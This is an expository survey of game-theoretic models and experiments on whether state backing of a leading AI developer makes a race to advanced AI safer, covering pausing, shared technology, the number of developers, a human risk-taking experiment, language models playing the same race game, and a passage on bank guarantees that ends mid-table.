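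Backing the cautious developer is safer than backing the complacent one if their beliefs differ enough and only the winner can cause a disaster. If their beliefs differ less, the sponsor may do better to back the less cautious developer. The first result does not hold if any developer can cause a disaster, because the complacent rival is still in the race and has fallen behind.

An appendix instead measures caution by how bad each developer thinks a disaster would be. In this version of the model, backing the less cautious developer is often safer, even when it rates a disaster as only half as bad as the other does. The less cautious developer reacts more strongly to competition, so a subsidy that puts it ahead reduces competitive pressure more. Its more cautious rival won't sacrifice much safety to catch up. If the sponsor backs the more cautious developer, the other one sacrifices safety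 to compete, and the more cautious one may be unable to make up for it.

This result is uncomfortable for a government that wants to reward responsibility, but it doesn't hold for all parameter values, and it assumes that both developers ultimately want to win. Jensen and colleagues say that the same consideration wouldn't apply to a developer that cared purely about safety. The model also covers only a single race, so it leaves out the effect on later races, where a government that had supported the less careful developer would have shown every other developer that carelessness is rewarded.

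### Subsidies tied to safe conduct

A sponsor could avoid some of these problems by giving the discount only in return for safety. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), an earlier model of rewards and penalties, gives some idea of how this might work. It models a race of many rounds between safe and unsafe developers. Safe developers move at speed 1 and pay for their precautions. Unsafe ones move faster but risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. Over time, developers tend to copy whichever strategy is doing best.

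If unsafe developers move at speed 1.5, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster. Above 78 percent, developers choose safety without any help. Below 33 percent, cutting corners is better even for the group as a whole, because a disaster in this model harms only the developer that causes it. Between those figures, the group would be better off if everyone were safe, but unsafe conduct tends to spread.

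Han and colleagues then let safe developers reward one another by giving up some of their own speed to make another safe developer faster. As with the compute discount, a large reward can work but a small one does little. By their formula, a reward that adds 0.5 to the recipient's speed and takes 0.25 from the giver's lowers the 78 percent threshold only to 72 percent. A reward that adds 3 and takes 1.5 lowers it to 44 percent, but makes the recipient four times as fast as before.

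Penalties, which slow unsafe developers down, usually worked at least as well as rewards when risk was in the middle range. Rewards did better only when they slowed the giver considerably and sped up the recipient by much more. But strong penalties also suppressed fast development when the risk was low enough to make it worthwhile, and rewards did not. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how large the risk is, and that penalties may be more effective when it is clearly high.

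Jensen and colleagues describe these incentives as government taxes and subsidies, but in the model they come from competing developers. This probably makes rewards look less effective than they would be if a government gave them. A developer that accepts rewards without giving any does better than one that gives them, so few keep giving them. A government isn't competing, so it doesn't have that problem. But it has to find out which developers are being safe, whereas in the model every developer can see what the others did in the previous round.

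Any developer that behaves safely can earn these rewards, so a rival that is behind has a reason to become more careful. But a discount for the champion alone gives that rival a reason to cut corners, even if the champion keeps every promise it made to get the discount.

Conditions on safety spending may also lose some of their effect if they leave developers free to speed up capability research. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, simulates three competing developers that start with 5 percent of their compute in safety, 50 percent in capability research and the rest in serving customers. When a rule raises the safety share to 25 percent, the developers raise capability research to 75 percent and leave nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent, but a rule that also set the pace of research would lower it to 4.1 percent.

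The model leaves customer revenue out of the developers' payoffs, and real developers couldn't abandon their customers so easily. The reaction still appears in a milder case. When Gan makes safety research 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if the developers kept their pace, but they speed up and it falls only to 66 percent. A sponsor that pays for safety compute would therefore want the same contract to limit capability research.

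The state might also want to pay early. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), which presents a related model of one regulated developer, finds that safety research does more good near the start of a period of rapid progress, because what the developer learns protects every later system. If the developer takes compute for this research from serving customers instead of from capability work, and uses more of it early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any capability. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, so the result about timing is more informative than the size of the effect.

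An ordinary economic argument also supports paying for safety specifically. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a company that supplies an AI system to competing businesses, and finds that the company may invest too little in safety because its customers get part of the benefit. A minimum safety standard raises investment, but a strict one lowers profits and might drive the supplier out of the market. The model covers everyday errors such as toxic output or bad advice, not catastrophes.

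### Limits of the compute model

Jensen and colleagues tested their claims numerically rather than proving them mathematically. Their program starts with a guess about each developer's spending, then adjusts each developer's spending in response to the others' until none would gain by changing it, which is a Nash equilibrium. They repeated this for many combinations of parameter values and accepted a claim if it held in every case they tested. They call the results robust observations about the model's behaviour, but there could be exceptions among the values they didn't test.

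In the model, developers can't enter or leave the race. This matters for the large-discount result, which depends on making the rival almost unable to compete. A real company with a 1 percent chance of winning might give up, and the champion would then be at least as safe as the model predicts. Or the company might sell its staff and technology to a stronger competitor, or ask its own government for help. In the table, the chance of disaster is highest, at 29.1 percent, when the rival gets a matching discount.

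As in the 2013 model, the developers choose only once, so the sponsor can't withdraw a discount from a developer that breaks its word. The sponsor in the model also knows exactly how productive and how cautious each developer is, which no real government does. Compute is the only input, but real developers also compete for researchers, and a discount on chips doesn't make more researchers available.

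Finally, the model assumes a single prize of fixed size. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of the wider field, observes that existing models mostly describe arms races or winner-takes-all contests, while advanced AI may support several products side by side. If the second-placed developer can still make a good profit, it has more to lose from a disaster and less reason to take risks to overtake the champion. A small subsidy to the champion would then do less to make its rival reckless, but the champion would also have less need of the subsidy in order to slow down.

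## Three models from 2026 on pausing, rivals and the number of developers

Developers in the 2013 and 2023 models choose their precautions once, but a real developer can pause, watch its rivals and start again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can do this. Each can run at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and change speed at any moment. A month at full speed adds one month of capability.

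Safety knowledge improves too, at a constant speed g, which is below 1 and outside either firm's control. It sets a *safety threshold*, the highest capability that carries no risk. When the more capable of the two systems is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits for good. The *hazard* is the rate at which this risk builds up, given here in percent a month. It stays the same or grows as the system gets further above the threshold. The existing system stays in use during a pause, so the hazard ends only when the safety threshold reaches that system's capability.

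### How long a lead lasts

Suppose g is 0.25, so that safety advances by a quarter of a month each month, and the leader's system is two months above the threshold. The leader must then pause for eight months to close this overshoot. If the rival races at speed 1 during the pause, it gains a month on the leader every month. A lead of G months therefore allows a pause of at most G months, in which safety advances by gG, so the leader needs a lead of at least eight months.

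A leader that reaches the threshold with some lead left can advance at the same speed as safety, 0.25, instead of stopping. It then loses three quarters of a month of lead each month, so four months of remaining lead would last a little over five months.

The table applies this arithmetic to several kinds of backing. The champion pauses until it reaches the threshold or the rival draws level.

| What the sponsor does | Lead in months | Overshoot in months | Position when the pause ends |
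|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 2 | At the threshold, no lead left |
| Adds three months to the champion's capability | 11 | 5 | 2.25 months above the threshold, no lead left |
| The same, and the rival's government matches it | 8 | 5 | 3 months above the threshold, no lead left |
| Sets the rival back by three months | 11 | 2 | At the threshold, 3 months of lead left |
| Pays for safety research that raises g to 0.4 | 8 | 2 | At the threshold, 3 months of lead left |

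Extra capability lets the champion pause for three more months, but it also adds twelve months to the wait for safety to catch up. Since g is below 1, a champion already at the threshold can never gain enough pausing time from extra capability to offset the extra overshoot. Neither setting the rival back nor speeding up safety research has this drawback. A champion well below the threshold could use extra capability without harm, at least until it reached the threshold.

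### When pausing pays

A firm's profit in the model grows by a proportion α for each month of capability it adds and shrinks by a smaller proportion β for each month its rival adds. Suppose α is 4 percent and β is 3 percent. If both firms race, their profits grow by 1 percent a month. If both advance only as fast as safety, with g = 0.25, their profits grow by 0.25 percent a month. Racing therefore adds 0.75 percentage points of monthly growth, or (1 − g)(α − β), but the firms risk losing everything.

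Because the hazard may rise during a race, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as the *effective hazard*, the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold worth the same to a firm. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium has two level firms staying at the threshold forever. These are equilibria in which each firm reacts only to the current capabilities and threshold. With the invented numbers, the firms would race despite an effective hazard of up to 0.75 percent a month, or nearly a 9 percent chance of disaster a year.

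Above this cutoff there is also a pacing equilibrium. Firms that are level with each other and have reached the threshold stay on it together. If one firm is ahead, the follower races to catch up. The leader races to a chosen distance above safety, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. That distance can be zero, in which case the leader pauses at once. If the hazard rises gradually, the leader may go a little further first, because the extra capability earns profit throughout the pause.

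Racing also remains an equilibrium until the effective hazard reaches a second, higher cutoff of (1 − g)α, which is 3 percent a month in the example. If a firm's rival will race regardless, the firm can't protect its profits from that rival by slowing down. It would give up the whole gain from its own progress, so slowing down is worthwhile only when the danger is greater.

Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the leader slows down to the speed of safety until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both are permanently safe. If the rival keeps racing, the leader ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start. Even this small loss is enough to make the leader race if it doesn't expect its rival to cooperate.

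A sponsor can affect both cutoffs. If it pays its champion for capability and so raises the champion's α from 4 to 5 percent, the champion gains 1.5 percentage points of growth from a joint race instead of 0.75. It then prefers racing at any effective hazard below 1.5 percent a month. Fudenberg and Koh consider a more general kind of profit and a hazard that never exceeds the upper cutoff. They show that under these conditions level firms can pace permanently only if each prefers pacing to a race, so paying one firm for capability can end pacing by both.

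Public safety research has the opposite effect. If it raises g from 0.25 to 0.5, one cutoff falls from 0.75 to 0.5 and the other from 3 percent to 2 percent, so both firms have more reason to pace. But the model takes g as given, so a champion can't raise it by moving its own staff to safety during a pause. The model therefore understates what a pause could achieve if the champion used it for safety work.

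### A wider lead can make the leader race

The case for state backing depends on a leader relaxing as its lead grows. In this model, a longer lead can make a leader race when it would otherwise have paused, but never the reverse. This result is part of the proof that the pacing equilibrium exists.

The reason is that a leader profits from its lead. If it pauses, its rival catches up, and the leader's profit shrinks as the gap closes. The longer the lead, the longer this decline lasts before both firms pace together, and with a long lead it lasts for years.

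The same values show the size of the effect if firms also discount future profits by 2 percent a month and the hazard is 1.5 percent a month anywhere above the threshold. For a leader at the threshold, racing forever is worth 40 months of its current profit. Slowing to the speed of safety is worth 57 months of current profit if its lead is tiny, but only 25 if the lead is enormous. The two options are worth the same at a lead of about 14 months. A sponsor that extended the lead of the developer it backs from 10 months to 18 would therefore cause that developer to switch from pacing to racing.

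This doesn't happen at every hazard. Above the upper cutoff, which is 3 percent a month here, a leader at the threshold advances only as fast as safety does, however far ahead it is. A leader that starts too far above the threshold races forever, even when pacing would have been possible closer to it, because the wait for safety would be too long and too dangerous. Extra capability can therefore push a champion past the point where a pause is worthwhile.

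The 2013 model gives a different result because its winner gains nothing from a wide margin, whereas in this model every month of lead brings in more profit. Real developers fall in between, since customers pay more for the best system but a company's profits can't grow exponentially forever. Fudenberg and Koh also count only the firms' own losses in a disaster, and note that firms that cared about others' losses would pace more readily. A state could care about those losses more than a company would, but it could also value the lead more.

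### Hidden progress

The model so far assumes that each firm can always see its rival's capability. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep new systems to themselves for a fixed time before deploying them. A firm can then start racing while its rival still thinks both are pacing. If the delay before deployment is six months and g is 0.25, the firm has a lead of 4.5 months by the time its rival finds out.

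Below the lower cutoff, joint pacing fails whatever the delay. Between the cutoffs, it lasts only if the delay is short enough. With the same invented values, the longest delay firms can tolerate is about 6 months at a hazard of 1 percent a month and about 19 months at 1.5 percent. Above the upper cutoff, firms can pace at any delay, because racing is too dangerous even when the rival can't see it.

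Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator follow their internal progress. State backing might lengthen it if the sponsor classifies the champion's work. In the 2013 model, secrecy sometimes made a race safer, but the teams couldn't respond to each other over time. When restraint depends on a rival's response, a sponsor that hides its champion's work makes it harder for the rival to hold back.

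### One developer's restraint and a common rule

Gan's model of three competing developers, in which a rule on safety shares led them to speed up research, compares a race with a pace that all three must keep. It covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a share of its compute for capability research and keeps to it for the whole period. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

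A developer's reason to hurry can be measured by the cut in cumulative hazard it would demand in return for one more month of delay. Under a common rule chosen to maximise the developers' joint payoff, that cut is 0.25 percentage points, which reflects only ordinary impatience. A racing developer demands about 8.3 points, of which 0.25 comes from impatience, 0.5 from counting only a third of the danger its speed creates, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

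| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, one slows alone | 0.06%, rivals 35% | 69 months, rivals 20 | 57% |
| Three developers, common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
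| Three developers, common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

When one of the three developers slows to the pace of the common rule, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This is about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it covered everyone. Most of the reduction comes from the restrained developer itself, since the chance would have fallen to about 61 percent even if its rivals hadn't reacted. The rivals also slow down, from 50 to 35 percent of compute, which brings the chance to 57 percent. By the model's formula, the restrained developer's own chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about one in eighty.

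A champion that pauses alone is in much the same position, except that it may start ahead. Gan's model doesn't cover a head start, because its developers are identical, with no visible leads and equal shares of compute. So the model can't show how much a subsidy would increase a champion's willingness to slow down.

One of Gan's comparisons suggests the most that a secure lead might achieve. If arriving early had no effect on who won the prize, the three developers would spend only 0.33 percent of their compute on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 12 percent. A state-backed developer that was certain to win would likewise gain little from hurrying. But in the comparison all three developers stop competing, whereas a state that secured victory for one would still have to deal with the other two.

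The table also shows that if a government imposed the common rule but would accept only a year's delay, the chance of catastrophe would be 47 percent instead of 6. Gan finds that the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety audits that six companies signed in September 2026, wouldn't slow the race because it doesn't limit speed.

All these figures are illustrative calibrations, not estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and set the strength of the contest so that three developers would choose to spend 50 percent of their compute on research. The length of the race is therefore assumed, while the model produces the 69 months under a common rule. If takeoff at full speed lasted less than about 13 months, no strength of contest would produce a race in which developers spend 50 percent of their compute on research.

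Gan repeats the exercise for a milder case, with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule lowers that to 3.8 percent. Racing developers would accept a month of delay if it cut the hazard by only 1.7 points. Removing the contest lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25 to about 10 percent, which closes 69 percent of the gap between the race and the common rule, compared with 91 percent in the main case. Even if a sponsor could settle who will win, a larger share of the problem would remain than in the main case, because each developer would still ignore most of the danger it creates for the others.

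### The number of developers

Merging two of Gan's three developers would cut research from 50 to 11 percent of compute. Merging all three would have the same effect as the common rule, since a single developer has nobody to beat and bears all the danger it creates. A foreign developer of equal strength would bring the number back to two. The calculation assumes that each developer has the same compute however many there are, so a merged developer that kept all the compute of its parts would move faster than calculated.

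Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead keep the industry's total resources fixed. Firms divide what they have between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely if they do. When more firms share the same resources, they put more of the total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

Each firm expects to gain from the arrival of AGI if there are fewer firms than the critical number, at which extra resources for everyone switch between lowering and raising the risk, and to lose if there are more. Firms that expect to lose still race because dropping out wouldn't stop the others. A firm that dropped out would give up its chance of the prize and still suffer any disaster. In both cases, more resources for every firm bring AGI sooner.

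A simple invented model shows why extra resources can raise risk in some cases and lower it in others. Each developer divides its resources between speed and safety. If it puts 25 percent into speed and wins, there is a 25 percent chance of disaster. A win without disaster is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth -1 to every developer, and developers discount the future by 5 percent a year. A developer that put everything into speed would take an average of 20 years to reach AGI with few resources, and 2 years with ten times as many.

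| Developers | Chance of disaster, few resources each | Chance of disaster, ten times the resources each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 14% |
| 2 | 24% | 21% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 27% | 28% |

In this model, the effect of extra resources on safety changes at three developers. With fewer than three, each expects to gain from AGI, so impatience pushes them towards speed. Extra resources shorten the wait, so developers lose less by adding precautions. With more than three, each expects to lose from AGI, which gives them some reason to go slowly. But when they all have ample resources, AGI will arrive soon whatever any one of them does. This weakens their reason to hold back, and they race harder.

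In this invented model, backing one developer can lower the chance of disaster, even though the same increase for all of them would raise it. If a sponsor multiplies the resources of one of five developers with few resources by ten, that developer puts only about 20 percent into speed, because it is now likely to win and has more to lose from a disaster. Its rivals become slightly less careful, putting 28 percent into speed, but they also win less often. The overall chance of disaster falls from 27 to 23 percent. The expected wait for AGI also falls, from 15 years to six and a half. The model does not count any benefit from safety research that takes time, so it leaves out the main drawback of that acceleration.

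Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list policies that can improve welfare in some circumstances, including consolidation, limits on resources and ways for firms to commit themselves. Another is cautious public entry, in which the state runs a careful developer of its own. This is an alternative to backing the leading company, and the state would not have to persuade a private developer to be careful.

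The invented model suggests that adding a public developer substantially lowers the risk of disaster only if that developer is both careful and large enough to win. Suppose three well-resourced developers are racing, with a 25 percent chance of disaster. Adding a public developer of the same size that behaves like the others, as it might if the government demanded speed, raises the chance to 27 percent because there is one more competitor. If the public developer puts only 10 percent of its resources into speed, the chance is 24 percent. The improvement is small because it wins only about one race in nine. With ten times the resources and the same caution, it wins more than half the time, and the chance of disaster falls to 17 percent.

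### Sharing technology so that the laggard stops

A leader might also reduce the pressure by publishing its capability findings. Gan finds that if developers published every such finding immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule, because nobody could get ahead and each would bear the full danger of its own research. In practice, developers would delay or omit some findings, and foreign developers would also benefit from what was published.

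In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider a more selective bargain between two states. In their model, research produces useful discoveries at random, and one of them is eventually transformative AI. The first state to reach it gains a lasting benefit, and the other suffers a lasting loss. New technology can also fail in ways that harm both states.

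Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the agreement, both start to race. If the agreement holds, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer failures because only one of them is experimenting. Stafford and Trager don't model spending on safety, but they expect the leader would feel less pressure to cut corners.

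Whether the states accept the bargain depends on the gap between them. In one example, a laggard that is one discovery behind prefers to race, because it might still win. At a gap of two, both sides accept. At three or more, the leader refuses, because it is likely to win anyway and no longer thinks the laggard's restraint is worth what it would have to give up. The laggard keeps racing even when it is far behind, since ordinary discoveries are valuable enough to justify the research. A subsidy that moved the champion from two discoveries ahead to three would therefore start a race between states that had been cooperating.

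If ordinary discoveries are worth less, a wide lead does end the race, because a developer far enough behind either accepts the bargain or gives up without one. A sponsor would therefore need to know how much ordinary discoveries are worth. A rival that can earn good money from second-best AI is unlikely to give up, however large the champion's lead.

Higher stakes sometimes make the bargain easier, whereas enmity in the 2013 model always makes the race more dangerous. In the example, the laggard loses 4 in every period after losing the race. If that loss is only 1, the leader won't share, however large or small the gap, because it has less to fear from being overtaken.

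Sharing technology with the laggard can work where paying it to stop fails. While the leader pays, its lead grows until the laggard is too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal or break it early. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader still has a reason to keep its word. A state that sponsors a champion would therefore have to accept a limit on the lead it is funding.

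Stafford and Trager compare the bargain to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Security guarantees from allies also help to explain why so few do. Some research finds that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. A bargain over AI would carry the same risk, because the technology a champion shared might help the laggard to race again.

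## An experiment on whether people who are ahead take fewer risks

The race models assume that developers work out which choice benefits them most and then make it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026 by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, reports how people behaved when they played such a race for money. The title overstates the results. The researchers registered hypotheses in advance about how much risk the players faced and how much risk they liked, but the data supported none of them. The findings about who was ahead are exploratory, meaning that the researchers looked for them after seeing the data, which makes it easier to mistake a chance pattern for a real one.

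### The rules of the game

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online and paired them, with each playing a company in a technology race. In every round, both players choose at the same time between Safe, which moves them 1 step, and Unsafe, which moves them 1.5 steps. The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so the average race lasts nine rounds. The player with the most steps wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players share them.

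Choosing Unsafe also earns a player slightly more points in each round. If both players choose Safe, they get 1 point each, and if both choose Unsafe, they get 2 each. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

Choosing Unsafe carries a risk at the end of the race, when the winner may suffer a setback and lose everything it earned. The chance of a setback is the winner's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. If the maximum is 60 percent, a winner who chose Unsafe in six rounds out of nine has a 40 percent chance of losing everything. The loser faces no setback and keeps its round payments.

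Under these rules, a player with a secure lead has a good reason to slow down. Suppose a player is sure to win a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent. One more Unsafe choice earns the player 1.4 extra points but adds almost 7 percentage points to the chance of losing more than 100 points, an expected loss of about 7 points. The gain slightly exceeds the expected loss only in the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent.

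The main preregistered hypothesis was that players would be safer with a maximum risk of 90 percent than with 60 percent. Players in both groups chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The researchers also expected people's choices among six gambles, made before the race, to predict how often they chose Unsafe, but they didn't. The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing the early results, and its players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. (One of the paper's captions has this difference the wrong way round.)

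### What a lead did to the odds

The main regression covers 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. It estimates how the odds of an Unsafe choice vary with the gap between the players and with what each did in the previous round.

When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by 26 percent (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a cut of 44 percent to almost no cut. At the 26 percent estimate, a player who would choose Unsafe half the time when level would do so 43 percent of the time when one step ahead and 57 percent when one step behind.

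That version of the regression controls for each participant's choice in the first round. Without this control, the coefficient is −0.238 and is not statistically significant (p = 0.113).

The effect of a lead also depends on the player's own last choice. If that choice was Unsafe, the coefficient is 0.466 higher (p = 0.011), rising from −0.296 to +0.170. Each step of lead is then associated with 19 percent higher, rather than lower, odds of another Unsafe choice. The table converts the coefficients for all four histories into odds. Its last column uses the model that the researchers preregistered for testing risk preferences, which also includes race position.

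| Previous round | Change in odds of Unsafe per step ahead | Without first-round choices | Preregistered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players Safe | −26% | −21% | −25% |
| Only the rival Unsafe | −8% | −4% | +11% |
| Only the player Unsafe | +19% | +23% | +7% |
| Both players Unsafe | +23% | +28% | +35% |

The p-values for the first row are 0.048, 0.113 and 0.064. The other rows add up several published coefficients, and the paper doesn't test whether each sum differs from zero. Two simpler regressions estimate a single effect of position across all histories. Each step of lead is associated with 11 percent higher odds of Unsafe play in one and 7 percent higher odds in the other, though neither result is significant at the 5 percent level. The abstract's statement that being ahead reduces Unsafe play is therefore true for some leaders at most.

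If this pattern is real, a lead would help an already careful champion stay careful but would do little to slow down one that has been racing. This is hard to reconcile with Jensen and colleagues' model, in which subsidizing the less cautious developer is often safer because that developer slows down more when it gets ahead.

The regression also fits a single slope to leaders and followers, so it can't show whether leaders took fewer risks or followers took more. A sponsor needs to know which, because a subsidy that puts one developer a step ahead puts another a step behind. In the example above, the champion's chance of choosing Unsafe falls by 7 percentage points and its rival's rises by 7. This shift still reduces the danger somewhat if, as in the game, only the winner can cause a disaster.

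The rival's last choice had a larger and more reliable effect than position. If a player had just chosen Safe, a rival's Unsafe choice raised the odds of switching to Unsafe by 83 percent (p = 0.002). The estimated effect was about the same as that of falling two steps behind, which happens when the rival has chosen Unsafe four more times than the player. A subsidy that pushed the rival to cut corners could therefore make the champion less careful too, even though the champion was further ahead.

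### How the leaders got ahead

The only way to get ahead in this game is to choose Unsafe more often than the other player, so winners always make more Unsafe choices than the players they beat. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) reports an average difference of 16 percentage points between winners and losers. Because the rules guarantee some difference, this result doesn't show that leading makes people reckless.

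The effect of a lead is hard to measure. People who are ahead tend to be those who like playing Unsafe, and they will probably keep playing it, which could hide any calming effect of the lead. The bias can also run the other way. A leader whose last choice was Safe has already begun to slow down, so the coefficient of −0.296 may partly reflect people who had already decided to stop racing. Adjusting for the first-round choice removes some of this bias, but one choice is a crude measure of a person's habits. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the coefficients as causal effects.

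### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues, including both authors from the human experiment, had language models play the same game in August 2026. They first refitted the regression from the human experiment and got main coefficients within 0.002 of the originals. This confirms the arithmetic but isn't a second test of the finding, because the data are the same. They also trained a program to predict people's next choices from five facts about the race. The rival's last choice carried 48 percent of the predictive weight and the gap carried 14 percent. The program's balanced accuracy was 54 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

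The seven models in the two-player comparison behaved very differently from one another. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, people 56 percent, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83 percent. The results on race position come from two small OpenAI models in races with three to five players. Some players had a persona, a sentence in the prompt that described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices for GPT-5-nano, counting players tied for first as leaders.

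| Persona given to GPT-5-nano | Leader | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Cautious | 6% | 15% | 12% |
| Moderate | 41% | 38% | 33% |
| Bold | 63% | 54% | 50% |

GPT-5-nano was safest when it led if it had no persona or a cautious one, but least safe when it led if its persona was moderate or bold. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal comes from the same selection problem as in the human data, since players that often choose Unsafe end up in front. Rank made little difference for the other model, GPT-5.4-nano. With no persona, it chose Unsafe between 84 and 87 percent of the time at every rank. When it was leading, a cautious persona lowered that rate to 3 percent and a bold one raised it to 99 percent.

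An instruction about risk therefore had far more effect than position in the race. Developers train language models to follow instructions, whereas companies have other reasons for what they do, so this is at most a hint that a sponsor's demands could outweigh any caution a company gains from being ahead.

The models also may not have understood the race. Pham and colleagues questioned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that took no part in the races by rank. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. In another check, which labelled the two choices P and Q, retelling the same game as a different story changed the model's behaviour when P meant Safe but not when Q did. Pham and colleagues did not assign rank at random, and they ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and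 number of players. They call the results exploratory.

### From the game to a subsidised developer

A subsidised developer gets its lead from the state, so it need not be the kind of developer that gets ahead by cutting corners. This might favour state backing. To test whether being given a lead makes players more cautious, researchers could give randomly chosen players a head start of one or two steps and see whether they played Safe more often than the others.

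An experiment by Kräkel, Nieken and Przemeck, in *Risk taking and investing in electoral competition*, comes closer to this. A challenger and an incumbent compete for office, and one can raise funds more cheaply than the other, as a champion can with compute. The challenger first chooses a risky or a less risky campaign, and then both decide how much to invest. The results support the idea that players with an advantage choose low risk to protect it, but players with cheaper funding were less consistent when the prize was large, as it would be in an AI race.

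A leader's best choice can also depend on its rival's gamble. In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) studied two-person contests and found that risk-taking depends on both the size of the lead and whether the two players' gambles tend to succeed or fail together. If the gambles succeed or fail together, a leader who copies the follower's gamble stays ahead whatever happens, while a leader who plays safe may be overtaken. Frontier developers that use similar methods may be in this position, because a risky shortcut that works for one will probably work for the other. The leader then has a reason to take the shortcut as well.

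In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero studied professionals competing for much larger rewards than £2 and found that those just behind the leaders took greater risks. The professionals were international weightlifters, according to an earlier version of the study, *Risk taking and performance in multistage tournaments*. Weightlifters must announce in advance how much they intend to lift, so the researchers could measure the risk separately from the result. Risk-taking increased down to sixth place, and athletes ranked lower went back to safer attempts. If developers behave in the same way, the most dangerous subsidy is one that leaves the rival slightly behind. A rival with little hope of winning may become more careful again, as it does under the largest discounts in Jensen and colleagues' model.

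Also, a setback in the AI race game cost the winner its earnings and hurt nobody else, whereas a failure of a very capable AI system could harm rivals and the public. Players might be more careful if they could hurt other people, or they might ignore harm they didn't have to bear. The experiment can't show which.

Because the loser is exempt from setbacks, losing on purpose can be a good strategy in the 90 percent group. A player who starts with Safe and then copies an Unsafe rival stays half a step behind and collects almost 2 points a round without any danger. When Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies, this was the only one that formed a Nash equilibrium at that level of risk. However, a real developer that finishes second can still deploy a dangerous system or be harmed by the winner's.

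The game had no sponsor to pay the leader extra for finishing early, tell it to keep its margin, or compensate a winner after a setback. As in the earlier example of a sponsor's rescue, compensation alone could reverse the leader's incentives. If a sponsor refunded 90 percent of a winner's losses from a setback, the sure winner in the 60 percent group would lose about 0.7 points instead of 7 by making one more Unsafe choice, which is less than the 1.4 points that choice earns.

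## Bank guarantees and risk-taking

Economists have studied how firms respond to state protection most closely in banks. The protection can be a written promise to repay a bank's lenders, or just a general belief that the government would step in. Theory gives two opposite predictions about its effect.

*Moral hazard* is the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. Most bank guarantees protect lenders, not owners, but the owners benefit too. Lenders normally charge a bank higher interest when it takes bigger risks. If they expect the state to repay them, they have little reason to charge more, so taking risks costs the bank less.

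The opposing argument is that a guarantee can make a bank more careful by raising its *charter value*, the worth of the profits it can expect from staying in business. (A charter is a bank's licence to operate.) A guarantee can raise those profits by lowering the bank's borrowing costs, and the bank then has more to lose if it fails. The case for backing a leading AI developer relies on a similar idea, that a company with a secure future will protect it.

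### How a guarantee changes a bet

Suppose a project pays a firm 100 with probability 0.5 and loses 120 otherwise. On average the firm loses 10, so it turns the project down. If the state promises to cover 60 of any loss, the firm would win 100 or lose 60, an average gain of 20. The state pays 30 on average, so the two together still lose 10. Any guarantee above 20 makes this project attractive to the firm, and with a guarantee of 60 the firm would accept a project with the same odds and possible gain that could lose almost 160.

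Charter value can reverse the decision. In the table, failure may also end the firm's business and with it the firm's future profits.

| Loss the state covers | Future profits the firm loses if the project fails | Firm's average result | Does the firm take the bet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −10 | No |
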